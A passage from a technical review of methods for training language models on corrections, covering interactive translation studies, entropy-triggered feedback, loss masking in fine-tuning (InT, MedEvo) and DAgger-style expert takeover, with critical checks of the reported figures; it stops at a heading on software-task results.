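The closest real comparison comes from translation. *Synslator* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that rewrites the rest of a sentence as soon as a translator changes a word. The study randomly divided ten experienced translators into two groups, which worked on the same Chinese–English projects for three weeks. One group used the interactive tool, while the other edited machine translations that stayed fixed. For 213,976 words, the interactive group needed 333.0 hours and the other group 376.4. The interactive group therefore translated 13% more words per hour overall, with weekly leads of 8%, 19% and 12%.

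Fixed translations correspond to the finished output in the worked budget, and the saving is similarly modest. Each group had about five people, so differences in the translators' own speed could explain some of the saving. The interactive group also had a box of suggested next words, so the continuations may not account for all of it. The researchers were testing their own employer's tool, and they did not train models on the two sets of translations to see which improved the models more.

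Reported savings are usually larger when the comparison is with a slower task. *IntelliCAT* (2021) reports that nine participants needed 52.9% less time with an interactive translation tool than when they translated from scratch. In *Editing with AI*, doctors took 27.9 seconds per answer with direct editing and 52.0 seconds writing from scratch, but they left most of the drafts unchanged. The answers they did edit took 50.2 seconds, which was not significantly different from writing from scratch. Directly edited answers were also longer, averaging 335 characters, or 264 for those the doctors actually changed, compared with 90 for answers written from scratch. Other doctors rated the answers from direct editing as more accurate and complete than those written from scratch.

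In a third condition, the doctors could not edit the text themselves and had to tell the model what to change. This took 46.4 seconds per answer overall, and 85.3 seconds for the answers they changed. The changed answers took an average of 2.6 instructions each, and some needed seven. The doctors said they had to work out an instruction and then check whether it had worked. Someone correcting a model mid-generation writes the replacement directly, so they don't have to work out an instruction, but they may still have to check what the model does next.

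Even correcting a machine's work directly may save little time. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) timed people who were labelling the meanings and roles of words in sentences. Starting from machine labels made them only slightly faster than starting from nothing. They partly changed 65% of the annotation sets and created another 17.5% from scratch.

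Frequent interaction can also move time from one stage to another. *StepWrite* (2025) tested a tool that helps people compose a text by voice, one question at a time. On writing tasks, participants spent 186 seconds drafting and only about 62 revising. The total of 248 seconds was still longer than the 154 seconds for ordinary dictation, a difference that a study measuring only revision would have missed.

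No published study appears to have timed interruption and full labelling on the same outputs and then trained a model on each set of data. *WordInferBench* (2026), which compares kinds of instruction for editing documents, has a suitable design. Nine annotators worked in three groups, and the researchers rotated the conditions so that everyone edited each document once and every document appeared in every condition. They timed each edit from when the annotator opened the document to when they declared it finished, and 2,520 edits remained after filtering. A study of corrections could use interruption, full editing and scoring as its conditions, then train a separate model on the data from each, with equal annotation hours per condition.

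### Asking for feedback only where the model is uncertain

Researchers in machine translation tried to reduce the reading and writing by choosing where to ask for help. They measured uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives the word v a probability p(v), the entropy of its next-word prediction is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. H is 0 when one word has all the probability, and about 1.39 (with natural logarithms) when four words are equally likely.

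*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation* (Lam, Kreutzer and Riezler, 2018) describes a system that collects a rating of the partial translation when its average entropy rises far enough above a running average, and again at the end of the sentence. The system updates the model after each rating and, if a partial translation scores at least 0.8 out of 1, keeps it as the prefix for the rest of the sentence.

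BLEU scores translations from 0 to 100 by how closely their words and phrases match reference translations. Training with about five ratings per sentence raised BLEU for French–English from 24.77 to 26.95, while training on one rating per completed sentence reached only 25.32. In a separate test, most of the rating requests could be dropped with little loss. Reducing them from about 16 to 5 per sentence lowered BLEU by 0.47 and slightly raised a second score based on matching characters.

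The 2019 system of Lam and colleagues moved from ratings to edits. It stopped at an uncertain point and asked about individual uncertain words, those with an entropy above 1. The user could keep or delete each word, and in one version could also substitute another. A kept or substituted word earned a reward of 0.5, and a deleted word −0.1. The system updated the model immediately, then generated a longer partial translation that had to respect the edits. Their comparison with full post-edits, which are complete corrected sentences, gave these results:

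| Training feedback | French–English BLEU | German–English BLEU | Feedback per sentence (French, German) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.70 | 22.66 | None |
| Keep and delete | 28.16 | 25.28 | 13.7, 13.1 edits |
| Keep, delete and substitute | 28.52 | 26.91 | 7.4, 7.7 edits |
| Full post-edits | 29.10 | 27.40 | A complete sentence |

With substitutions, the model achieved 87% of the improvement that full post-edits gave in French and 90% in German, compared with 79% and 55% without them. Substitutions also roughly halved the number of edits, since supplying the right word once is quicker than rejecting several wrong ones. On the character-based score, training with substitutions did slightly better than training with full post-edits in both languages.

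These figures don't measure human effort, because Lam and colleagues simulated the users in both papers. In the 2018 paper, a program calculated the ratings by comparing each partial translation with a reference solution. In the 2019 paper, the program compared words at the same position, which led to some odd feedback. For example, it rejected "amount", a good translation, because the reference had "quantity". The system then offered "volume" and finally "supply", which were worse. A real translator would probably have accepted "amount", but would also have spent time reading the source and each partial translation, which the simulation doesn't count.

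The full post-edits were also simulated, by training on reference translations that averaged about 23 words. A person editing a finished sentence keeps the words that are already right, so comparing 7.4 edits with 23 words would be misleading. At 40 words a minute, typing 5.6 substituted words (the French average) takes 8.4 seconds, and typing 23 words takes about 34. But if the editor of the finished sentence also needs to change only 5.6 words, the typing time is the same.

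The evidence from real people is better for the online updates. In *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits* (Karimova, Simianer and Riezler, 2017), 29 translation students corrected machine translations of patents. Over about 4,500 interactions, the translations needed significantly less editing when the system learned from the students' corrections as they worked. The students corrected complete sentences, so the saving came from fewer errors in later sentences, not from shorter corrections. In principle, mid-generation corrections could both be shorter and reduce later errors.

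### Marking passages and letting the model rewrite them

CH-Wang and colleagues measured how much longer annotation takes when people who are already reading whole outputs also give local feedback. Their annotators read pairs of long answers to questions about documents, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked boxes to give their reasons and chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for the choice alone, an increase of 9%. The researchers collected 1,303 disliked passages from 277 responses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had written the responses, then rewrote those passages one at a time.

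Highlighting about ten passages and ticking some forty boxes took only 36 extra seconds. The researchers suggest that people who choose between two difficult answers already have to work out what is wrong with each, so recording it takes little extra time. This would also apply to mid-generation corrections when the alternative is a careful comparison. But the evidence is indirect, because the annotators marked finished outputs and didn't have to stop the model, write replacement text or wait for generation to resume.

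The researchers then trained several versions of the same model, each using the feedback differently. Four people compared the versions' answers, and the researchers converted their 263 judgements into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. A version with a 169-point lead is expected to win about 73% of comparisons.

| Training data | Preference pairs | Elo | 95% interval for the difference from the best model |
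|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Fine-tuning on the final rewrites | 0 | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
| Choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Sample of the step-by-step edits | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| All step-by-step edits | 1,303 | 1634 | Best model |

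Models trained on step-by-step edits beat those trained on ordinary choices by 169 points, but the uncertainty interval only just excludes zero. With an automated judge making 2,898 comparisons, the difference was 253 points and the interval was much narrower. The methods also differed in other ways. The researchers picked the best of several training losses for each, partly because DPO can break down on such similar texts, and they had first fine-tuned the models trained on edits on the final rewrites. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the whole procedure than for the value of local feedback alone.

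CH-Wang and colleagues also calculate that their method is more than nine times faster per preference pair. Choosing between two answers yields one pair in 419 seconds, while their protocol yields 10.4 pairs in 455 seconds. Those 10.4 pairs are the original choice plus one pair for each disliked passage, with an average of 4.7 such passages per answer. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts every pair as equally useful. Pairs from one response share a prompt, an annotator and most of their text, so the tenth pair probably improves the model less than the first.

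A formula from survey statistics gives a sense of how much this could matter. If m observations from the same source have a correlation of ρ with each other, they carry about as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 10.4 pairs and a ρ of 0.1, this gives 5.4 independent pairs, which would make the method about five times faster. With a ρ of 0.5, it would be only 1.7 times faster. These numbers are only illustrative, because the values of ρ are assumptions and the formula describes estimates of an average, not the training of a model.

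The Elo results are a more direct test. A model trained on all 1,303 step-by-step pairs scored only 14 points higher than one trained on 277 of those pairs, taken from the same responses. That difference is well within the margin of error.

CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs and instead cite a rise in Elo from 1612 to 1634 for 9% more annotation time. However, both of those models used the same highlights and so needed the same annotation time. Highlighting takes 9% longer than a plain choice, so the relevant rise is from 1465 to 1634.

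The annotators also agreed moderately on which answer was better, but their agreement on exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues think that people mostly left out problems they would have agreed were problems if asked. Two people correcting the same output might therefore well stop it in different places. Having a second person confirm each stopping point would roughly double the human work.

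### Edits that people make anyway

The cheapest corrections are those that users make for their own purposes. *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) proposed learning from users who improve a system's output without making it perfect, and such an edit still yields a preference pair.

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, extended the idea to language models trained with DPO. They measure the quality of an edit by the share of the possible improvement that it achieves. If R is the value of a text to the user, an edit has quality α when

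R(edit) − R(draft) ≥ α × [R(best possible text) − R(draft)]

If a draft is worth 60, the edited version 70 and the best possible text 100, then α is 10/40, or 0.25. Tucker and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best possible text is at most

(average ranking loss + average noise) / α

The ranking loss is the penalty for wrongly predicting which text the user prefers, and the noise covers edits that fall short of the assumed quality, including those that make the text worse. Small edits therefore allow learning, but the guarantee weakens as α falls. When α is 0.25, the limit is four times as high as when α is 1, although actual performance may be much better than the limit.

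In experiments by Tucker and colleagues, a stronger model stood in for the user and rewrote the last few tokens of each response. Rewriting just the last five tokens was enough to improve a 7-billion-parameter model's summaries of posts. In other tests, the simulated user supplied a complete response meant to be slightly better, and the model kept learning even when that response was actually worse in over a third of the summarisation pairs. Tucker and colleagues expect real users' corrections to work better than edits at the end of a text, because people would fix the worst words first.

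The training runs used tens of thousands of comparisons. At 1.7 minutes each, 40,000 paid corrections would take more than 1,100 hours. A developer whose writing assistant already has many users might collect the same number from their edits at no extra labelling cost. Tucker and colleagues simulated their edits because collecting them from people would have been "too expensive".

Gao and colleagues go further by not fine-tuning a separate model for each user. Their system instead uses a language model to infer from past edits what a user prefers, such as bullet points or an informal tone, and adds this description to later prompts. This takes up to three extra model calls per response but aims to reduce the total amount of editing over time. They too tested the method on a simulated user, played by GPT-4.

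Some feedback requires no editing. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, train a model using signs in a conversation that a reply has failed, such as the user rephrasing a request or expressing frustration. These signs are easy to collect, but they don't include a replacement text. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, describe such feedback as noisy for training.

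Edits have a related weakness, because users fix only what bothers them enough. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, one doctor left in advice that patients could wash their hair after one week because he didn't consider it completely wrong, although he would have said two. A developer who treated every unedited answer as approved would train the model to keep giving that advice.

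## Supervised fine-tuning on corrections: which tokens to train on

The simplest way to train on a set of corrections is supervised fine-tuning. A corrected output has three parts (prefix, correction and continuation), and the developer has to decide which of them the model should learn to write. In one comparison, models trained with different choices solved between 111 and 202 of 235 mathematics problems.

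### The loss mask

The fine-tuning loss needs only one addition, a number mₜ for each token:

loss = −Σ mₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss mask is a sequence with a 1 for each token that counts toward the loss and a 0 for each token that serves only as context.

The corrected pen solution consists of the prefix "3 × 12 = 36", the correction "36 + 5 = 41" and the closing sentence "There are 41 pens." If the model assigns these parts probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, each conditional on the text before it, their losses are 0.22, 2.30 and 0.11.

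| Parts that count | Mask (prefix, correction, continuation) | Loss | What the model practises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0, 1, 0 | 2.30 | Adding correctly after a correct multiplication |
| Prefix and correction | 1, 1, 0 | 2.53 | Starting with the multiplication, then adding correctly |
| Correction and continuation | 0, 1, 1 | 2.41 | Adding correctly and stating the answer |
| Everything | 1, 1, 1 | 2.63 | The whole solution |

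Here the correction makes up most of the loss, because it is the only part to which the model assigns low probability. In a long solution, the correction may make up only a small part of the loss. Suppose a prefix has 3,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.3, and a correction has 150 tokens with an average loss of 1.5. The prefix then adds 900 to the loss and the correction adds 225. Training software often divides the total loss by the number of tokens included in it, so including this prefix would also reduce the weight of each correction token to about a twentieth of what it would be if only the correction were included.

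Training on the prefix may change the model little, even if the loss there is large. The model wrote the prefix itself, and if it trained on many fresh samples of its own text, the updates would cancel out on average. But repeating a single saved prefix over several passes through the data makes the model more likely to begin that problem the same way.

### Training on an output with no ending

The first two masks leave out the closing sentence, so a developer using them can delete it from the training text. A model can therefore train on an output with no ending, provided the software adds no end token after the correction. The model could already finish a solution before this training, so in use it continues past the point where the training text stopped.

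Long training on unfinished texts might still weaken the model's tendency to finish its answers, because nothing in the data reinforces it. Intervention Training (InT), the method of Yang and colleagues, uses texts that stop at the correction, but the training is short. With 1,076 texts, batches of 64 and four passes through the data, the model receives only about 67 updates, at a low learning rate. The trained models still reach final answers, since they could not otherwise score on the tests described below.

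### How InT produces a correction

InT uses the same model to solve problems and to correct its own solutions:

1. The model attempts a problem and gets the wrong answer.
2. It then receives the problem, a reference solution and its failed attempt, which the prompt presents as a student's work. It checks the attempt step by step for the first critical error, meaning a false statement or a logical fallacy that ruins the argument and that the attempt never repairs.
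3. It writes one replacement step in the student's voice. The step should point towards the solution without giving the final answer.
4. It continues from the prefix and the correction 32 times. If no continuation reaches the right answer, the training program discards the correction.
5. The developer fine-tunes the model on the prefixes and corrections that remain, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning with final rewards.

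The method depends on comparing solutions being easier than producing one. A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to compare its attempt with a correct solution and find where the two first differ.

The replacement step can nearly give away the answer. In one of the paper's sample outputs, the problem is to find the smallest possible number of distinct blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in an infinite sequence of integers that never settles into a repeating cycle. In the failed attempt, the model claimed that a finite number of blocks would force the sequence to repeat. The correction suggests looking at sequences of zeros and ones, and adds that a known example has exactly k + 1 distinct blocks of length k. It passed the model's own check for giving away the answer because the number 2,026 doesn't appear in it, but substituting 2,025 for k gives that answer. When a model succeeds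 after such a correction, its success is partly due to the reference solution.

### Whether the model succeeds after a correction

Before training on the corrections, Yang and colleagues tested whether the corrections helped the model solve problems. They took 334 olympiad-level problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts and had it continue from several different texts.

| Text from which the model continued | Problems solved at least once | Average success rate |
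|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 40 of 334 | 0.0984% |
| Prefix | 31 | 0.0726% |
| Prefix and the original wrong step | 29 | 0.0713% |
| Prefix and its own correction, written without a reference solution | 47 | 0.171% |
| Prefix and its own correction, written with a reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |
| Prefix and a correction by Qwen3-4B, a version built for reasoning | 73 | 2.65% |
| Prefix and a correction by a 30-billion-parameter model | 101 | 2.87% |

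The correction raised the success rate 22-fold compared with continuing from the error, although more than 98% of the continuations still failed. Fresh attempts solved 40 of these supposedly unsolvable problems, so the fair comparison for coverage is 80 against 40. Deleting the wrong step without replacing it made almost no difference. Cutting before the error did help in another test, which used a smaller model, e3-1.7B, and corrections by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model solved 98 of 235 problems from scratch, 120 from the prefix alone and 145 with the correction. Those problems were probably easier for the model, since it solved far more of them from scratch.

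Without a reference solution, the model's own corrections solved only seven more problems than fresh attempts, which could be chance. Most of the benefit seems to come from access to a correct solution. A person who corrects a model also needs to know the correct solution. The larger model's corrections did better than the model's own on both measures. The reasoning version's corrections succeeded more often but covered fewer problems. Yang and colleagues explain that it often ignored the instructions, for example by starting to solve the problem itself halfway through the comparison.

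The two result columns are inconsistent with the 32 attempts per problem that the paper reports. Solving 29 of the 334 problems takes at least 29 successful attempts, which is 0.27% of 334 × 32, but the success rate in the table is 0.0713%. About 128 attempts per problem would fit both columns. The comparison still holds if every row used the same number of attempts.

A reference solution can also help at the start of an attempt. On 176 other hard problems, Yang and colleagues gave the model part of the first third of the reference solution as a hint. The model solved 11 problems with the hint alone, 18 with a correction alone and 25 with both, so hints and corrections may address different difficulties.

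### Which tokens InT trains on

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned a model in four ways and compared the results on 235 problems.

| Training text | Problems solved | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix and correction, keeping only corrections that led to a right answer | 202 of 235 | 7.71% |
| The same without this filter | 196 | 5.06% |
| Correction only, with the prefix as context | 162 | 2.87% |
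| Prefix, correction and continuation | 111 | 2.31% |

The paper doesn't name the model in this comparison, but it was probably e3-1.7B with Gemini's corrections, since the appendix uses 235 problems from the same collection in that setting. If so, the untrained model had already solved 98 of them, and training on complete solutions barely helped. The models may also have trained on corrections to these problems, in which case the table shows how well they learned those problems, not how well the training generalizes to new ones.

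The researchers include the prefix in the loss because a correction is only useful after the beginning it was written for. If the trained model starts the problem differently, it may make a different error that the correction doesn't address. In the pen example, "36 + 5 = 41" doesn't help a model that begins with "3 + 12 = 15". The fall from 202 to 162 fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the experiment didn't measure how often the trained models wrote the saved beginnings. However, work on agents that hand over to an expert partway has found that the prefix is better left out of the loss.

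The stated reason for leaving out the continuation is that imitating one correct ending would narrow what the model tries during later reinforcement learning. The results in the table support the choice of mask, but they come from models tested straight after fine-tuning, so they can't show what happens during reinforcement learning. Leaving out the continuation may help for other reasons. A continuation may be thousands of tokens long, so its terms could outweigh those of the correction in the loss. Successful continuations are also rare on problems this hard, and a rare success may contain a lucky guess that isn't worth imitating.

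The filter is the simplest to justify, because a correction that never leads to a right answer may be wrong or useless. It changed coverage by only six problems, though the success rate rose by half. It also removes a lot of data, since only 1,076 of the 4,048 problems in the main experiment had a correction that led to at least one success.

### An error in the printed objective

The paper's formula for fine-tuning differs from its algorithm. Let s₀, s₁, s₂ … be the steps of the failed solution, k the number of the first wrong step, and c the correction. Leaving out the prompt, as the paper does, training according to the printed formula would increase

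log π(c | s₀ … sₖ₋₁) + Σ log π(sₜ | s₀ … sₜ₋₁), with t running from 0 to k

The sum runs to k, so it includes the wrong step. In the pen example, s₀ is "3 × 12 = 36", s₁ is "36 + 5 = 31" and k is 1. Training would raise the probability of both "36 + 5 = 41" and "36 + 5 = 31" after the same prefix. If the two had equal weight, the loss would be lowest when each had a probability of one half.

The algorithm instead joins the steps before the error to the correction and trains on the result, which doesn't contain the wrong step. The paper's written explanation also describes training on those earlier steps and the correction. The formula is therefore almost certainly a misprint, and its sum should stop at k − 1.

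### What the training changed

Fine-tuning raised the probability of the corrections on both training problems and unseen problems. It also raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in k attempts, for every k tested from 16 to 1,024, although this test used only 32 problems from each group. The later reinforcement learning can learn from even an occasional success.

Yang and colleagues compared InT with fine-tuning on reference solutions, on solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and on complete rewrites by the model itself. InT's texts were the most likely under the original model, followed by the model's own rewrites, DeepSeek-R1's solutions and the reference solutions. On their project page, the researchers note that the more likely the text, the better the model performed after fine-tuning, with InT best and reference solutions worst. They don't claim that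 likelihood caused the difference.

InT's training text has a high average likelihood partly because the model wrote most of it unaided. InT's corrections were mostly under 200 tokens long, while complete attempts averaged nearly 7,000. In the earlier example of a 3,000-token prefix and a 150-token correction, the average loss is 0.36 per token, but the correction alone averages 1.5.

Training on unlikely text also raised the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, while InT left it close to its original level. Yang and colleagues argue that high entropy is a poor starting point for reinforcement learning because it makes the model's attempts too random. Training longer to lower the entropy risks disrupting reasoning patterns that already work.

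These are the results after 400 steps of reinforcement learning. The first two tests measure single attempts, while AMO-Bench and Apex Shortlist count a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT November 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Mean of the four tests | Training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 41.6% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 25.1% | 5.5% |
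| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 23.5% | 46.5% | 35.2% | 22.7% | 32.0% | 13.5% |
| RL with hints | 16.9% | 47.3% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 29.9% | 23.1% |
| Reference solutions, then RL | 11.6% | 27.5% | 25.2% | 20.5% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Complete rewrites, then RL | 15.5% | 38.7% | 36.7% | 23.9% | 28.7% | 23.2% |
| InT, then RL | 25.6% | 49.8% | 36.2% | 28.2% | 34.9% | 28.8% |

The paper's main claim is a gain of nearly 14 percentage points on 40 problems with easily checked answers, which the researchers selected from IMO-AnswerBench. Reinforcement learning alone accounts for almost 12 of those points, and InT adds about two. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone also narrowly outscored the larger gpt-oss-20b (23.4%).

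The paper's averages, 33.7% for InT and 28.3% for reinforcement learning alone, include the training problems. Without those problems, InT leads by 3.0 points on the four tests. This is a useful gain if it holds up, but the table gives only one result per method and no spread across training runs. InT leads by 15 points on the training problems, so its clearest benefit is that the model can start learning from problems it used to fail every time.

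*Patching Gaps In LLM Reasoning With Interventional Training* describes an earlier version of the method, which used corrections from an outside expert, or oracle, and solved 16% more hard test problems that had previously yielded no successes. According to the paper, correcting one step takes much less work than writing a full solution. In the later paper's experiment with Gemini as the oracle, e3-1.7B was trained with InT and then with reinforcement learning on 64 problems. It averaged 29.7% on seven tests, compared with just under 28% after reinforcement learning alone on more than 1,200 problems. Most of that lead came from two of the tests, and it scored lower on one.

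### Cost compared with a process reward model

The usual alternative is to train a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution. Yang and colleagues consider InT much simpler and less compute-intensive. They point out that training Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, one series of process reward models, took about three million rollouts and complex filtering.

Estimating the value of each step in a failed 100-step solution takes 3,200 continuations, at 32 per step. InT instead needs one call to write the correction and 32 continuations to check it. Checking corrections for all 4,048 problems takes about 130,000 continuations.

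The computing needed to find suitable problems makes the comparison less clear. To find problems that the model never solved, Yang and colleagues allowed it 64 attempts at each of about 103,000 problems and 128 at each of another 4,400. That could take up to seven million attempts, or fewer if the program stops trying a problem after the first success. Other methods for very hard problems would need a similar search, so it may be unfair to count all of it as part of InT's computing. Yang and colleagues didn't train a process reward model for comparison, so their results don't show which method improves a model more for the same amount of computing.

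### MedEvo: training on the whole corrected solution

In *MedEvo*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the opposite choice about the continuation. Their models answer questions about medical images, such as X-rays and heart traces. When a solution fails, GPT-5.6-sol looks for the first error that matters, without being given the correct answer, and writes a short hint, such as an instruction to look again at part of the image. The model being trained keeps its prefix, reads the hint as part of its own message and writes the rest, with up to five tries.

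A new continuation becomes training data only if it passes four checks. The final answer must be right, the prefix must end before the error, and the continuation must not invent findings or repeat itself. The fourth check concerns whether the model can learn from the text, and it uses two measures:

- The loss on the continuation when the model has the question and image, divided by the loss when it has only the prefix. The ratio must lie between 0.35 and 0.85, so the question must make the continuation more likely, but not by too much.
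- The average loss per token on the new continuation minus that on the original wrong ending. The difference must lie between 0.02 and 0.30. The model must still prefer its mistake, or there is little to learn, but a repair that is too unlikely is also excluded.

The loss covers every token of the answer, including the hint. For the pen problem, the training text might be "3 × 12 = 36", "Check the last digit when adding the loose pens", "36 + 5 = 41", and "There are 41 pens." If the loss excluded the hint, the model would practise adding correctly after advice it won't receive in use. Including the hint also teaches the model to give itself the advice. This reason is sensible, but Wang and colleagues don't compare different masks. They also compute both measures of learnability without the hint, although the model then trains with it.

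Each of three rounds collected new solutions and repairs, then retrained the original model on the updated data. Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy on seven medical tests rose from 65.57% to 69.12%, compared with 66.93% after fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model. Three training runs gave similar results, with a low of 68.84%. Successful repairs covered only about a quarter of the 81,293 training questions in the first round, and the data also included solutions the model got right unaided, so the gain doesn't come from repairs alone.

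The most useful ablation compares ways of repairing a solution in the first round:

| Repair method | Repairs that succeeded | Test accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the prefix, give a hint for the specific type of error | 71.8% | 67.22% |
| Keep the prefix, give the same general hint every time | 64.5% | 64.20% |
| Give a specific hint, rewrite the whole solution | 57.8% | 63.20% |
| Rewrite the whole solution without a hint | 36.7% | 61.16% |

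The untrained model scored 65.57%, so three of the four methods made it worse. With the same type of hint, accuracy was four percentage points higher when the prefix was kept than when it wasn't. But keeping the prefix wasn't enough by itself to improve the model, since training on repairs made with a general hint also lowered accuracy.

The share of successful repairs also doesn't reliably predict how much the model will learn. Wang and colleagues compared the 8,000 questions with the longest failed solutions with 8,000 random ones. Repairs to the longest solutions succeeded less often (55.7% against 67.5%), yet training on them gave higher accuracy (66.78% against 64.35%). The longest solutions may have belonged to harder questions. Increasing the number of hints per failure from one to three raised accuracy only slightly, from 66.78% to 67.01%, and with eight hints accuracy was 64.10%.

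The choice of questions mattered in later rounds. Wang and colleagues used 5,000 separate questions to find the model's weaknesses and then collected more repairs in those areas. Without this feedback, accuracy after the third round was 66.67%, lower than after the first. Leaving out information about medical topics gave 67.53%, and leaving out the types of error gave 66.21%. When they used the training questions to find weaknesses instead, accuracy on those questions rose to 78.00%, but test accuracy fell to 64.01%, below the model's accuracy before training.

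Repaired reasoning can be unsound even when it reaches the right answer. In one published example, the model first found no clear signs of fluid around the lungs in a chest X-ray. It was then given a hint to check again for three specific signs. The model ruled out the other options, chose fluid, and only then described all three signs as present. Human reviewers judged that 78.5% of the repairs they examined were properly based on the image. Training on every token also teaches the model to imitate the reasoning in the other 21.5%.

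MedEvo doesn't contradict InT's result on continuations, because the settings are so different. MedEvo has no reinforcement learning stage after fine-tuning, so the worry that training on continuations will narrow later exploration doesn't apply. It also selects continuations more strictly and mixes them with many ordinary correct solutions. But only InT compared training with and without the continuation. For hard mathematics, it makes sense to start by training on the prefix and correction, and to add the continuation only if a test on new problems shows a benefit.

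## Letting an expert take over the rest of the output

In most of the methods so far, an expert, either a person or a stronger model, supplies a short correction and the model in training writes the rest. The expert can also finish the output. This takes more of the expert's time, but it shows the model a complete recovery from its own mistake. The idea comes from DAgger, an algorithm for training machines to imitate an expert.

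### DAgger

In imitation learning, a student learns to act as an expert would. The simplest way is to record the expert doing the task and fine-tune the student on the recording. The student then trains only on states that the expert reached, where a state is everything that bears on the next action. For a language model, the state is the text so far. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the expert's advice in states that the student reaches. DAgger is short for dataset aggregation, and it works like this:

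1. The expert performs the task, and the student trains on the expert's actions.
2. The student performs the task itself. The expert can take some of the turns at random, fewer in each round.
3. For every state in the run, the expert gives the action it would have taken there.
4. The developer adds these labels to the data from all earlier rounds and retrains the student on the whole pool.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 several times, the developer keeps the version that does best on validation tasks.

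Suppose the student writes "3 × 12 = 36" and then "36 + 5 = 31". The expert labels the state after the first step with the correct next step, "36 + 5 = 41". The expert also labels the state after the mistake, perhaps with "Wait, that should be 41". From the pooled data, the student therefore learns both to avoid the error and to recover from it.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. When the student trained only on laps that a person had driven, more laps didn't help, because the laps were all very similar and showed little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the student almost never fell off after five rounds of about 1,000 labelled images each, and never after fifteen. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the student trained on recordings of the expert kept getting stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped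 from a distance and never stood right next to one.

The benefit was smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. The student's previous guess makes up only a small part of the next input in that task, whereas everything a language model writes becomes input for what follows.

### How errors grow with length

Let a task have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a run. Suppose a student trained on recordings differs from the expert with probability ε per step, measured in the expert's states. Then

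J(student) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

At each of the T steps, the student has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. After that it may be in states it never trained on, where nothing limits its errors, so it can lose up to T steps. Its expected loss over all T steps can therefore be as high as about T × ε × T, or T²ε.

For 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, this allows 25 extra mistakes. The actual number can be much lower, but quadratic growth does occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which each prediction depends on the previous one. At the same error rate, the formula for that example gives about 9.4 mistakes in 50 steps, compared with 0.5 if errors did not carry over.

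Now measure ε in the states that the student itself reaches. The limit becomes

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where u is the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert acts from then on. The proof compares hybrid runs, in which the student acts for some number of steps and the expert finishes. Moving the switch one step later changes a single action, in a state that the student reached. The two differ there with probability ε on average, and a difference costs at most u. Moving the switch through all T steps adds up to uTε. With u = 2, the example allows one extra mistake instead of 25, although ε may be larger here, because the student's states are messier and agreeing with the expert in them is usually harder.

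If the expert can undo a mistake in a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the total error grows linearly with T. If a mistake is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T, and the total error grows quadratically again.

DAgger guarantees that after roughly uT rounds, at least one of the students stays within the second limit plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single model on the pooled data. The guarantee assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss does not have this shape as a function of its parameters, so the result supports using DAgger with language models but does not prove that it works.

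### On-policy expert corrections

DAgger's labels are single actions, and in a long task there is often no way to test whether a single action was good. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) therefore let the expert finish the task, so that a test can check the result. The student writes the prefix, and the expert writes the correction and the continuation.

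Their tasks are software bugs. An agent reads files, edits code and runs commands for up to 80 turns, then submits a patch. They collect the data as follows:

1. A program picks a switch turn at random between 0 and 30.
2. The student works until that turn. If it submits a patch earlier, the program discards the run.
3. The expert takes over with the full history, reformatted in its own command style. Nothing in the prompt indicates that another model wrote the earlier turns.
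4. The project's tests check the final patch, and only runs that pass stay in the data.
5. A filter removes runs with the same command three times in a row, or with 20 or more file-reading commands in a row.
6. The student trains on the expert's turns. Its own turns and the computer's responses serve only as context.

Switching to the expert at a random point doesn't require anyone to detect an error. Chen and colleagues found that random cuts usually fall after the decisive mistake, a drawback when the same model has to continue. A stronger expert may still recover from there, and those are the states where the student needs help.

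In the paper's example, the bug is in yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. The student spends most of its 29 turns repeatedly reading pieces of the same three files. The expert reads two more pieces, finds the faulty check, writes a short script that reproduces the error and changes the code until all the tests pass. The example has well over 20 file-reading commands in a row, so the filter as described should have removed it, yet the paper presents it as part of the training data.

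### Results on software tasks

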